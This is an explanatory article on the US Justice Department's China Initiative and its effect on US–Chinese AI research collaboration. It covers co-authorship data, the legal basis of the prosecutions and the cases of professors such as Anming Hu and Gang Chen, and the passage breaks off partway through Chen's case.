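# The China Initiative and the decoupling of US–Chinese AI research

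## How were American and Chinese AI researchers connected before 2018?

The China Initiative was a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage and technology theft linked to China. It ran from November 2018 to February 2022 and pursued suspected spies and thieves, as well as university scientists who had not reported Chinese jobs or money. Meanwhile, other parts of the US government investigated grant holders, barred some Chinese graduate students and tightened the terms of research funding, and several of these measures have since grown stricter. The initiative and these measures all affected a scientific relationship that the two countries had built over four decades. No other pair of countries wrote as many papers together on artificial intelligence (AI).

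Scientific cooperation between the United States and China dates from 1979, when the two governments normalised relations and signed a science agreement. According to *How U.S.-China Tensions Have Hurt American Science* (Mazzocco and Mei, 2022), cooperation was most successful in public health during the first two decades, then spread to universities as more Chinese graduate students joined American laboratories. *Recent Developments in China-U.S. Cooperation in Science* (Wagner, Bornmann and Leydesdorff, 2014) reported that by the early 2010s each country was the other's most frequent research partner.

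An author's *affiliation* is the institution printed with their name on a paper. *Co-authorship* between the US and China means that at least one author has an American affiliation and at least one has a Chinese affiliation, regardless of citizenship. A paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford and a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing therefore counts as a US–China paper, but one by the same person and a Stanford colleague does not. *Disclosure* means telling a funder, an employer or the tax office about foreign posts, money and affiliations. *Decoupling* is the weakening of ties between the two research systems, which scholars track through joint papers, citations and the movement of people.

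### Joint papers

Across all of science and engineering, the number of papers co-authored by American and Chinese researchers rose from 2,122 in 1996 to 55,382 in 2018, according to the National Science Board's *Internationally coauthored S&E publications, by selected region, country, or economy pairs*. The number co-authored with researchers in Britain, the main US partner in 1996, only quadrupled over the same period. By 2018, about 10% of all American science and engineering articles had a Chinese co-author, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *America and the International Future of Science*.

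Some of that growth is just size: China published far more, so it published more with everybody. The National Science Board's *Publications Output* offers a correction, an index that divides China's share of America's international papers by China's share of the whole world's international papers:

$$IC_{xy} = \frac{C_{xy}/C_x}{C_y/C_w}$$

Here $C_{xy}$ is the number of papers the two countries wrote together, $C_x$ and $C_y$ are each country's international papers, and $C_w$ is the world total. A value of 1 means the two countries collaborate as much as their sizes imply. The Board's counts give about 0.80 for 1996 and 1.17 for 2018, so the two countries went from collaborating less than their sizes implied to collaborating somewhat more.

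The partnership between American and Chinese researchers was the largest in AI, but it accounted for a small share of either country's papers. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, a study of 464,373 journal articles from 1991 to May 2020, found Chinese co-authors on 14.0% of American AI papers and American co-authors on 11.8% of Chinese ones, or roughly 14,000 joint papers. British co-authors, the next most common on American papers, appeared on 4.1%. These figures are averages over three decades and exclude conference papers, where much of the leading work in machine learning appears. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which included conference papers and covered 2000 to 2019, similarly found that fewer than 12% of AI papers with a Chinese author also had an American one. More than 70% had only Chinese authors.

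From 2000 onward, American and Chinese AI researchers collaborated less than would be expected by chance, and the shortfall became more significant over time even as the number of joint papers grew. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, found this by comparing actual collaboration with simulated networks in which each country kept, on average, its real number of partners and joint papers, but was matched with partners at random. Citations between the two countries followed the same pattern. These findings are compatible with the Board's index, which covers all of science and uses a simpler benchmark. They mean that the two AI communities were drifting apart, in relative terms, well before the China Initiative began, so the Initiative cannot account for the whole of any later gap.

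Papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers were cited unusually often. Min and colleagues found that 6.1% of joint AI articles from 2017 to 2021 were among the most-cited 1% worldwide, compared with 4.9% of American articles without Chinese authors and 3.3% of Chinese articles without American authors. They still found a difference in citations when they compared joint papers with single-country papers that had the same year, venue and number of authors. However, stronger researchers may find foreign partners more easily, and this matching cannot rule out that explanation.

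In *Beijing's central role in global artificial intelligence research*, AlShebli, Cheng and colleagues (2022) measured how far each city links "Western" AI research (the US and Europe) with "Eastern" (everywhere else), and Beijing scored higher than all other cities combined. Beijing cited Western cities heavily, while Western cities cited Eastern ones less than the volume of Eastern work would predict. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found that China passed Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American authors in AI safety, the research meant to keep AI systems from causing harm, though most American safety papers had no foreign author.

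### Graduate school and after

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences attributes much US–China co-authorship to Chinese scientists who earned a doctorate or held their first research post in the United States. Roughly 80% of Chinese students who earned American doctorates stayed in the United States. Most of the others returned to China with connections to their American supervisors and classmates, and many collaborations start from such connections.

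The best evidence on AI careers comes from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which many in the field consider its top research meeting. Scientists from the US and China submit papers and meet there. About 100 Chinese-educated scientists had work at the 2009 conference, and MacroPolo (2019), a think tank at the Paulson Institute, estimated that the number grew about tenfold over the next decade.

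MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) traced where the 2018 authors came from and where they went. About a quarter of the 3,824 authors were Chinese-born. Of these, 59% were at American institutions and 33% at Chinese ones, and nearly 60% had attended graduate school in the US. The papers chosen for oral presentation, the most selective category, had 113 authors. Ten were Chinese-born, and all ten were at American institutions or about to join one. The broader figures are imprecise because they are based on a random sample of 69 authors with Chinese surnames. The 59% could easily be off by ten percentage points, and the estimate that 78% of the US-trained group stayed with American institutions is based on only fourteen people.

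MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) used a better sample, drawn from NeurIPS 2019, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts at 675 researchers. The conference fell just outside the period, but the researchers' careers began earlier. Of those studying or working in the United States, 29% had taken their first degree in China. Among Chinese researchers who had done graduate work in the United States, 88% stayed there and 10% returned to China.

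Some researchers had ties to institutions in both countries. A professor in the US might host visiting scholars from a Chinese university, spend summers there, or hold a second paid post there. American universities did little to discourage this, and Mazzocco and Mei note that scholars in some fields had been under pressure to expand international collaboration. Publication data are a poor record of these arrangements. The National Science Board counts an article as an international collaboration if it lists addresses in more than one country, so a single author with a job in each country could produce one alone. If the author left the second job off the paper, it would not appear in the data.

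### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Companies also connected researchers in the two countries, most notably through Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. Microsoft (1998) announced the laboratory in November 1998 as its second research centre outside the US and planned to spend $80 million on it over six years. Later known as Microsoft Research Asia, it was next to Tsinghua University and hired heavily from Chinese graduate programmes. Its alumni later became Alibaba's chief technology officer and Baidu's president, and others founded AI start-ups.

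MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019) traces the careers of four researchers at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. In 2015 they published deep residual learning, or ResNet, a technique that made it practical to train neural networks with many more layers than before. Within four years the paper had over 25,000 citations, more than any other paper in any field from those years. All four had trained in mainland China or Hong Kong, and all four later left the lab. Kaiming He, the lead author, joined Facebook's AI laboratory in California. Xiangyu Zhang and Jian Sun went to Megvii, a Chinese computer vision company that sells to the state's surveillance system. Shaoqing Ren co-founded a self-driving car company in Beijing.

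It is hard to say whether the United States gained or lost from Microsoft's laboratory, as MacroPolo acknowledges. Without the laboratory, China's AI industry would probably have developed more slowly. If the US government had forced Microsoft to close it in 2012, the team might have moved to Seattle, or done the same work at Baidu or in a Chinese military laboratory that did not publish its research.

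ResNet also shows how the statistics can miss ties between the two countries. It is a Chinese paper if classified by the authors' address, but an American one if classified by the location of the employer's headquarters, the rule MacroPolo used for its NeurIPS figures. It isn't a joint paper under either rule, though it is one of the field's best examples of entangled research.

### The rule that kept research open

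Almost all of this was legal, and much of it was *fundamental research*, which American policy had protected since the Cold War. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as NSDD-189, defines this as basic and applied science whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The definition excludes industrial development, product design and other work that a company or government would normally keep to itself.

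President Reagan issued the directive after years of argument over Soviet access to American science. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had concluded that a good deal of technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open publication contributed little to it. Based on that finding, NSDD-189 made it policy that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded university research, the government must classify it, and agencies should decide whether to do so before they award the money. The government may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified work unless a statute provides for it.

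COGR, an association of research universities, interprets this as exempting fundamental research at universities from export controls, with no limits on who may take part. A professor could therefore put a Chinese doctoral student on an unclassified machine learning project without a licence and publish the results online. But *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned early on of a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum.

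NSDD-189 covers research and its results but has no provision on who else may be paying the researcher. This mattered later, because the government could leave every paper open and still prosecute a professor for hiding a second salary. The Corson panel was also assessing the Soviet Union, which had never sent students to American laboratories on anything like the Chinese scale, so its reassurance about publications did not obviously apply to people.

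### Why Washington grew wary

For most of this period, few American officials worried about Chinese AI, because China had little of it. Three Chinese policies helped change that.

China responded to its brain drain with *talent programmes*, state schemes that pay researchers abroad to work in or with China. It announced the best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, in 2008. Many countries try to lure scientists home, but Mazzocco and Mei explain that American officials were bothered by the Chinese programmes' lack of transparency and some common practices. Scientists drew salaries or held grants in both countries at once, and senior recruits brought their research with them. Some also failed to tell their American funders. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites a later tally of 154 rule violations by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Nine were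 breaches of confidentiality in peer review, and the other 145 were failures to disclose. Failure to disclose is a real problem for a funder trying to work out who else is paying for a project, but it is much less serious than espionage.

*Military-civil fusion* is China's policy of sharing technology between civilian institutions and the armed forces. If a Chinese university laboratory passes useful work to the army under this policy, its American partners cannot rely on its civilian status to keep their research out of military use. The 2020 US order that made the policy a ground for refusing visas went further, describing it as an effort to "acquire and divert foreign technologies" for military use. The concern applies readily to AI because a method for recognising objects in photographs also works on drone footage.

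The Chinese army can read a published paper without a co-author in California, but part of what researchers know never gets into papers, such as which approaches failed or how to get a training run to work. AlShebli and colleagues make the general point that this kind of knowledge travels with people. Much of the disagreement over academic ties is about how valuable this unwritten knowledge is, and to whom. With 88% of the US-trained Chinese researchers at NeurIPS staying in America, a good deal of it was flowing into American institutions.

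In July 2017, China's State Council published a national AI plan with the goal of leading the world by 2030. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2019) notes that some Americans saw it as the start of a technological contest. But Min and colleagues find that the plan's main tasks were similar to those in the AI research strategy the Obama administration had issued the year before. The plan also provided for international collaboration and participation in international conferences. However, it came out amid American complaints about stolen intellectual property that led to tariffs in 2018, and its 2030 target made the rivalry easy to describe as a race.

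Ish and colleagues at the RAND Corporation compared the mix of topics in each country's English-language AI papers up to 2018. In the 2000s, Chinese work resembled American work from some years earlier, and after 2010 the two countries' topics became more alike. The RAND team looked for a point at which competition between the governments had begun to affect what researchers published, but did not find one. Similar topics do not prove that the researchers were in contact, since both sides could have been pursuing the same breakthroughs.

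## What was the China Initiative, and why did it begin and end?

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on 1 November 2018, six days before he resigned. Sessions (2018) said in *New Initiative to Combat Chinese Economic Espionage* that the Justice Department had charged nobody with spying for China from 2013 to 2016, but had charged three people since the start of 2017. It was also prosecuting five cases of theft or attempted theft of trade secrets for the Chinese government. He took these figures as a sign that Chinese espionage was growing quickly, but they could also be explained by prosecutors looking harder for it.

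He also announced that a grand jury in San Francisco had indicted Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned chip company, along with the Taiwanese company UMC and three individuals. It accused them of stealing memory-chip secrets worth up to $8.75 billion from Micron, an American manufacturer. UMC later pleaded guilty to trade secret theft and paid a $60 million fine. But a federal judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in February 2024, so the case announced at the programme's launch produced no conviction for economic espionage.

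The initiative began during a trade dispute. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Session’s China Initiative Fact Sheet* (2018) cites two government reports from earlier that year. One was on China's trade practices, including its sponsorship of hacking, and the other was on its "economic aggression". Sessions added that China had broken its 2015 public commitment not to target American companies for economic gain.

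John Demers, the head of the department's National Security Division, led the programme. He worked with a senior FBI official, the head of the Criminal Division and five US attorneys, who are the chief federal prosecutors in their districts. Most of the ten goals Sessions gave the group had little to do with universities. They included pursuing trade secret theft cases, reviewing foreign investment, protecting telecommunications supply chains and making people who lobbied for China register as foreign agents.

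The initiative covered academics under its second goal, a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning people who pass technology to a foreign state without being intelligence officers. The fact sheet's examples were researchers in laboratories, universities and the defence industry. In the Department of Justice's *The China Initiative* (2020), a review of the programme's second year, officials called academia one of the most vulnerable sectors because it was so open. They objected in particular to Chinese talent programmes' contracts, which generally required recruits to publish in the Chinese institution's name, let it claim rights over their results, and recruit other scientists.

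Joining a talent programme was legal, as Demers's deputy Adam Hickey acknowledged in the same review, and the research was not always a trade secret. The department justified prosecution by arguing that researchers who lied about their Chinese ties kept universities and funders from checking for conflicts of interest.

### What prosecutors had to prove

The initiative created no new crimes. Prosecutors relied on existing laws, which differ a great deal in what they have to prove.

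| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | How they used it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) | The defendant knowingly stole a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or its agent | Theft for the Chinese state |
| Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | The defendant knowingly stole a commercial trade secret for someone else's economic benefit, intending or knowing that this would injure its owner | Theft for a competitor or a start-up |
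| Wire fraud (§ 1343) | The defendant intended to cheat someone out of money or property through a material deception, and used electronic communications to do it | Grant applications that left out Chinese posts or funding |
| False statements (§ 1001) | The defendant knowingly and wilfully lied to the federal government, or concealed a fact, on a matter that could have influenced its decision | Answers to funders or federal agents about Chinese ties |
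| Acting as an unregistered agent (§ 951) | The defendant acted in the US under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the Attorney General | Couriers, recruiters of informants and people who harassed Chinese dissidents |

A *disclosure case* is a prosecution for failing to disclose information that includes no charge of theft or spying. For example, a professor might leave a paid post in Wuhan off a federal grant application. To convict the professor of making false statements, prosecutors need the form, evidence of the post, and proof that the professor knew the answer was false and that it mattered to the agency. They do not need to show that any secret existed, that anyone in China received it, or that the Chinese government was involved.

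An economic espionage charge against the same professor would probably fail, because a trade secret has to be secret and fundamental research is meant for publication. Because of this openness, which NSDD-189 protected, prosecutors had few theft charges to bring against university scientists.

Disclosure cases had their own difficulties, because an omission is a crime only if the researcher understood the question and the answer could have made a difference. The cases therefore depended heavily on what each agency's rules required at the time. Wire fraud charges raised another problem, because a researcher who had done all the work in the grant could argue that the agency had lost nothing. Tax and bank-account charges avoided both problems, and prosecutors added them where they found unreported Chinese income.

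Even in corporate cases, the department often chose the easier charge. An article on JD Supra, a legal analysis website, noted that the trade secret indictment of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, did not allege that the state owned or controlled the company, which the theft statute does not require. But the article called the choice of statute "curious" for a programme whose stated purpose was to counter threats to national security.

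### Why the counts differ

The department never published an official total of China Initiative cases. The fullest count is a database that Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review published in December 2021 with their article *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*. It contains 77 cases and more than 150 defendants, about 90% of them of Chinese descent. *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024) gives the number of individual defendants as 148, and the database's larger figure probably includes companies.

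The reporters started with the press releases on the department's webpage and looked up each case in the federal courts' online records. As they explained in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (2021), the press releases sometimes did not match the court documents well. The reporters also added cases that officials had acknowledged as part of the initiative but left off the page, such as the prosecution of Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

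The department's own numbers were smaller and changed over time. In *Criminalizing China*, a critique of the programme, the law professor Lewis counts 39 examples on an official information sheet from March 2020. The advocacy group APA Justice, in *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, counted 71 prosecutions in June 2021. The department's 2020 review gives five economic espionage cases and more than ten trade secret cases with some link to China, but these figures exclude cases with other charges. The law firm Dechert's briefing *Department of Justice Year-End Update Shows “China Initiative” Prosecutions Are Alive* (2021) cites 21 prosecutions in the November 2021 update as evidence that the Biden administration was continuing the programme.

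Part of the problem was that nobody had defined what counted as a China Initiative case. The Department of Justice's press office, which maintained the online list, said it contained cases "with a nexus to the PRC [People's Republic of China]". That could cover almost any case with a link to China, and for a time the list included a turtle-smuggling case.

The department also removed cases that had failed. It revised the page on 19 November 2021, two days after the MIT Technology Review reporters sent it questions. By their count, it deleted 17 cases with 39 defendants and added two cases with five. APA Justice compared the new version with June's and found at least 20 deletions and about four additions. The deleted cases included all seven on the June list in which a scientist had won an acquittal or dismissal. Taking people the government had failed to convict off a list of threats from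 China was fair to them, but anyone who used the revised page to judge the programme would have overestimated its success rate.

### Theft, spying and undisclosed jobs

Some of the thefts were serious and led to convictions. The Department of Justice (2021) listed the conviction of Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, for attempted economic espionage and trade secret theft. A jury convicted Xiaorong You of economic espionage. A scientist at an American petroleum company received two years in prison for stealing information worth more than $1 billion, and a former CIA officer received 19 years for conspiring to pass defence secrets to China.

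It is harder to say how much of this was due to the initiative. The list covers prosecutions since the start of 2018, and Belgium had already extradited Xu to the United States before Sessions announced the initiative. The department would presumably have prosecuted a foreign intelligence officer without it.

The FBI's caseload was the other main argument for urgency. In the 2020 review, FBI Director Christopher Wray said the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case nearly every ten hours, or almost 900 a year. Lewis also quotes Wray's counts of about a thousand investigations in February 2020 and more than 2,000 in June, and calls the difference a marked increase. But the February figure covered attempted theft of American technology, while the June figure covered anything that "link[ed] back to the Chinese government". The June category is broader, so the number of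 theft investigations may not have doubled.

The FBI can also open an investigation on a tip and close it without finding a crime, and most people under investigation are never prosecuted. The caseload therefore measures how much effort the FBI was putting into China, not how much theft there was.

Among scientists at American institutions, disclosure cases were far more common than theft cases. MIT Technology Review's reporters classed 23 of their 77 cases as matters of "research integrity", their term for failures to disclose Chinese ties. APA Justice listed the charges in 24 cases against academics and government scientists. Eighteen included charges under the false-statements law, only two included trade secret theft, and none included economic espionage.

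In one of the two theft cases, a married couple at a children's hospital in Ohio pleaded guilty to stealing research and selling it in China. Prosecutors dropped the other case. By spring 2022, ten of the 24 cases had ended in a guilty plea or verdict, nine had ended in dismissal or acquittal, and five were still open.

Five of the nine failed cases differed from the usual disclosure cases in that prosecutors had charged visiting researchers with hiding ties to the Chinese army on their visa applications. Prosecutors dropped all five within four days in July 2021. The Justice Department had claimed wider success from these investigations in its 2020 review, reporting that a large number of researchers with undeclared military ties left the country after the FBI began interviewing people and the State Department closed China's consulate in Houston. If so, concealment was fairly common, although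 the Justice Department gave no figure and leaving the country does not prove theft.

Andrew Lelling, the US attorney in Massachusetts and a member of the initiative's leadership, later explained the number of disclosure cases by saying that espionage takes longer to investigate. That is plausible because a grant form is much easier to obtain than evidence of a foreign government's instructions. But it also means the programme's results partly reflected what was easy to prosecute. The American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology's *Two years of the DOJ's China Initiative* reported that the Justice Department had by then convicted only three academics, none of them for economic espionage.

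### Did the programme single out people of Chinese descent?

The 90% figure is limited evidence of unequal treatment. A programme that pursues theft for China will mostly charge people with connections to China, and most of those people will be of Chinese descent even if prosecutors treat everyone alike. The fairer comparison is with people who did the same thing without the Chinese connection. In disclosure cases, those people would be American professors who hid German or Israeli salaries, but the department had no programme to look for them.

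The Economic Espionage Act, which covers both economic espionage and trade secret theft, allows a better test because prosecutors have used it against all kinds of defendants since 1996. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a study by the lawyer Andrew Kim, estimated defendants' ethnicity from their names. People with Chinese names made up 17% of those charged under the Act from 1997 to 2009 and 52% afterwards, while the share of other Asian defendants stayed at 9%. Stanford SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, which describes research on 253 cases from 1996 to 2021, reports that the rise in prosecutions of people of Chinese descent accelerated under the Trump administration.

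The increase began well before the China Initiative. It could mean either that prosecutors had become more suspicious of people with Chinese names or that China had begun to steal more. Names don't show which explanation is right, and they don't distinguish an engineer working for a Chinese state company from an American citizen born in California.

Conviction rates are more useful because, if prosecutors accept weaker evidence against one group, more of those cases should fail. Kim extended the research to 2020 in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021), written for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. According to MIT Technology Review, Kim found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely to be charged under the Act and significantly less likely to be convicted. This is the strongest statistical evidence of bias, though a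 fair comparison must exclude defendants who stayed in China, since American courts cannot try them.

The two sides also disagreed about how much of the theft benefited China. The Department of Justice (2020) stated that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state, and that about 60% of trade secret cases had "at least some nexus to China". Its list still gave the same figures 16 months later. In a speech reported by The Washington Times (2020), Hickey gave higher figures of more than 90% and more than two-thirds for the period since 2011. In Kim's study, just under half of all defendants were accused of stealing secrets to benefit China.

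These figures may be consistent, because they measure different things. Economic espionage charges always involve a foreign state, so China's share of them doesn't measure its share of all trade secret theft, most of which has no foreign government behind it. A "nexus" is also a much weaker link than a benefit. Kim counted defendants across both offences and over a longer period. China was by far the largest foreign source of the problem by every figure, but officials tended to quote the ones that made its share look largest.

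Critics also relied on individual cases. Gorski and Toomey (2021), lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, argue that prosecutors regularly charged scientists of Asian heritage with other offences on "weak, stretched, or flatly wrong" theories. One of their main examples is Xiaoxing Xi, a Temple University physicist whom the government accused in 2015 of sharing a sensitive technology with China. Prosecutors had the facts wrong and dropped the case months later. The case came three years before the initiative, which suggests that the problem lay in how investigators interpreted ordinary scientific contact with China, and that ending the initiative would not necessarily fix it.

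Lewis objects to the initiative's name, and her criticism would apply even if every defendant were guilty. She argues that grouping cases by country confuses individuals' motives with Chinese government policy, so that someone who hid a second salary out of greed looks like part of a national campaign.

### Why the department dropped the name

Matthew Olsen took over the National Security Division in late 2021 and soon began a review. In January 2022, during the review, prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen. On 23 February, Olsen announced that the China Initiative was "not the right approach" and that a broader strategy covering China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would replace it (Olsen, 2022, *Countering Nation-State Threats*).

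Olsen had heard complaints from civil rights groups that the programme encouraged suspicion of Asian Americans at a time of rising hate crime, and from scientists that the grant cases were frightening researchers away from legitimate work. He agreed that grouping cases under the China Initiative name had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to China-related conduct. He considered the perception a security problem too, because the Chinese government also targets Chinese Americans, and they are less likely to report it to a department they distrust.

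But Olsen did not accept that the department had been biased. He maintained that genuine national security concerns had driven its actions, and Ambrose (2022), in *Discarding ‘China Initiative’ Label, DOJ Pledges Prosecutorial Restraint on Research Security*, reported that Olsen had found no racial bias. This finding deserves some weight because he could see files that outsiders could not. However, he described the review's purpose as "forward-looking". Its aim was to assess whether the framework still served the department's needs, which is different from auditing past decisions for discrimination. He gave no data in the speech to counter Kim's.

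In practice, the department changed how it would handle academic cases. Olsen promised that the National Security Division would actively supervise them and weigh the evidence of intent and materiality, as well as the link to national or economic security. A case without a strong link could go to civil lawyers or the funding agency. Researchers who voluntarily corrected earlier omissions and settled the matter with their agency would have a good argument against prosecution.

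Under this policy, a disclosure case needed more than false information on a form. But the policy guided prosecutors' discretion and did not change the law, so a later administration could abandon it without congressional approval. It also did not end existing cases. Three professors were awaiting trial at the time, and Olsen told reporters he was comfortable with the cases still pending.

The reaction in Congress split along party lines. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Democratic chair of the House Science Committee, called the initiative the "wrong solution to a real problem". Marco Rubio, then the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that the decision to end it showed the administration did not understand the Chinese threat. Some former officials thought little of value had been lost. David Laufman, who had run the department's counterintelligence section, told Michigan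 Public (2022) that the department could prioritize China without "an inflammatory moniker".

### Attempts to bring it back

Republicans in the House of Representatives kept trying to restore the programme. In September 2024 the House passed two bills that opponents described as a revival, but the initiative stayed closed. The next serious attempt was a provision in the spending bill for fiscal year 2026. According to Samson's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (2026), lawmakers removed it after 82 civil rights organisations objected. President Trump signed the final act, which funds the Justice Department, on 23 January 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026).

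Five months later, some defence lawyers argued that the programme had returned without the name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor in private practice in Boston, told an online panel in June 2026 that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Seth (2026) reported in *‘China Initiative 2.0’* that Fisher described a large increase in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. Agents had searched some of his clients' homes and stopped other clients at the border. He acknowledged that most of these investigations had not led to indictments.

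Fisher has worked on both sides of such cases, so he is well placed to notice a change. But people hire him because they are under investigation, and a busier practice in Boston doesn't show how many researchers are under investigation nationally. His claim is also hard to compare with the original initiative, because it concerns investigations, while the best-documented part of the initiative was its prosecutions.

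Clay Zhu, a California lawyer on the same panel, thought the government had moved from criminal prosecution to civil enforcement, which attracts less attention and works better. The department had already used civil enforcement during the initiative. In 2019 the Van Andel Research Institute in Michigan paid $5.5 million to settle allegations that it had failed to disclose Chinese grants to two of its researchers. A civil case requires less proof than a criminal one and usually puts nobody in prison. Olsen had recommended civil remedies for less serious cases, so the shift Zhu described partly results from the 2022 reform. Civil enforcement may be kinder to individual researchers, but it makes the government's activity harder to track because the evidence in a settled case is seldom tested in court.

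There have also been criminal cases, several of them over biological samples. Federal agents arrested Youhuang Xiang, a researcher at Indiana University, in November 2025 and accused him of smuggling *E. coli* material and hiding his membership of the Chinese Communist Party. He spent four months in detention, pleaded guilty to smuggling in April 2026 and was deported. Colleagues said he had obtained the samples in a routine way. Carrying undeclared biological material through an airport is a different offence from leaving a job off a grant form, but both involve a researcher's failure to declare something.

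Prosecutors have charged five Chinese researchers at the University of Michigan, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Campus police report sheds new light on suicide of University of Michigan* (2026), a strongly partisan source. Danhao Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the university, died by suicide in March 2026, shortly after federal agents questioned him. The timing has made his death a focus of the campaign against the investigations but does not establish why he died.

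The Trump administration has not restored the initiative by name, and officials have announced these prosecutions one at a time. Some of its other decisions suggest that it is doing less to counter foreign influence. At a House hearing on Chinese espionage in June 2026, the Democratic congressman Greg Stanton complained that the administration had dismantled the federal offices that tracked foreign influence.

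Prosecutors still use the laws behind the original programme in cases outside universities. On 1 December 2026 a grand jury charged a Chinese citizen with acting as an unregistered foreign agent and making false statements to federal agents, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026). CBS News' *Feds accuse Chinese citizen of gathering intel in U.S* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege she repeatedly visited the United States to collect intelligence for the Chinese Communist Party under the cover of working for a Beijing think tank. Prosecutors will have to prove that she was working for the Chinese state, which a typical disclosure case does not allege.

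## What happened to the academics who were charged?

Most of the public attention went to four professors: Anming Hu at the University of Tennessee, Gang Chen at MIT, Franklin Tao at the University of Kansas and Charles Lieber at Harvard. Prosecutors charged none of them with spying or theft. A judge acquitted Hu, prosecutors dropped the case against Chen, and an appeals court overturned Tao's conviction five years after his arrest. A jury convicted Lieber on every count.

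### Anming Hu

Hu is a nanotechnologist and a Canadian citizen who joined the University of Tennessee in 2013. FBI agents came to his office in April 2018 because they suspected economic espionage. According to WPLN, a Nashville public radio station, they asked about a lecture he had given in China and urged him to attend a conference there and report back. He denied belonging to the Thousand Talents Plan. The lead agent later testified that he had believed him, but the investigation continued. In *Guilty until proven Innocence*, a set of slides about his case, Hu says he was under surveillance for a year and a half.

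Hu had mentioned his NASA grants in that first interview, and they became the basis of the charges. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral collaboration with "China or any Chinese-owned company". Hu had a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology, which he left off the University of Tennessee's forms asking about outside jobs. Prosecutors argued that by hiding the post he had caused Tennessee to give NASA false assurances that it was obeying the ban. They charged him with three counts of wire fraud and three of causing false statements, so they had to prove that he meant to cheat NASA and that he knew the assurances were false.

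The judge set out mixed evidence in *United States of America v. Anming Hu* (2021), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee. Hu had answered "no" on six forms that asked whether he worked for another organisation. His Beijing contract paid about $4,700 a month for at least two months a year, a minimum of roughly $9,400. The University of Tennessee's conflict-of-interest policy gave payments above $10,000 as an example of what to disclose, and the provost agreed in court that a summer job paying less would not be a conflict. Hu's annual activity reports to the university also listed papers that showed both his affiliations. One of the two investigators who testified had never looked at those reports, and the other had not read them all.

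Hu had also told NASA's side about his Chinese contacts. While preparing his first proposal, he offered a letter from a colleague at the Beijing university describing their long collaboration. A scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory cut the reference and told him that NASA did not allow such arrangements. That warning counts against Hu to some extent. But Tennessee stated in its standard letter that the ban did not apply to its faculty, staff and students, and prosecutors could not show that Hu had seen the 2015 guidance in which NASA extended the ban to Chinese universities.

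Hu was the first professor charged under the initiative to go to trial, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The jury deadlocked in June 2021, and Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu that September. He gave two reasons on the fraud counts. First, he held that wire fraud requires an intention to harm the victim, and NASA had received the research it wanted, though he accepted that it might have refused the grants had it known about the Beijing job. Second, even under a broader definition of fraud, he found too little evidence that Hu understood the ban to cover his job. Hu had first left the post off a form in 2013, more than two years before he applied for any NASA money, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had approached him. Varlan acquitted Hu on the false-statement counts because of the same doubt about his understanding (Thomas, 2021, *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist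 as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative*).

Two of the fraud counts concerned a $50,000 agreement from 2018 that the government could have stopped. A Tennessee administrator heard about the investigation before signing it and had the university's lawyers ask federal agents what to do. The agents said to go ahead. It is hard to see how the government could later call the agreement a fraud against NASA.

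Hu spent much of the case under house arrest in Knoxville while his wife and children lived in Canada, and he borrowed from relatives to pay his lawyers. The University of Tennessee fired him in October 2020 because he could not renew his permission to work in the United States. He returned in February 2022 with tenure and back pay. Associated Press' *University of Tennessee at Knoxville reinstates professor acquitted of ties to China* (2022) reports that the university also gave him laboratory space similar to what he had lost and $300,000 to restart his research.

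### Gang Chen

Federal agents arrested Chen at his home on 14 January 2021 in front of his wife and daughter, according to The Daily Northwestern (2025). He had led MIT's mechanical engineering department until 2018. McEvoy and Farrenkopf (2022), lawyers who advise on research integrity, list the charges as two counts of wire fraud, one of failing to report a foreign bank account and one of making a false statement. Prosecutors mainly accused him of concealing Chinese affiliations from the Department of Energy when he applied for a grant. They needed to show that he did this deliberately and that the information could have affected the department's decision.

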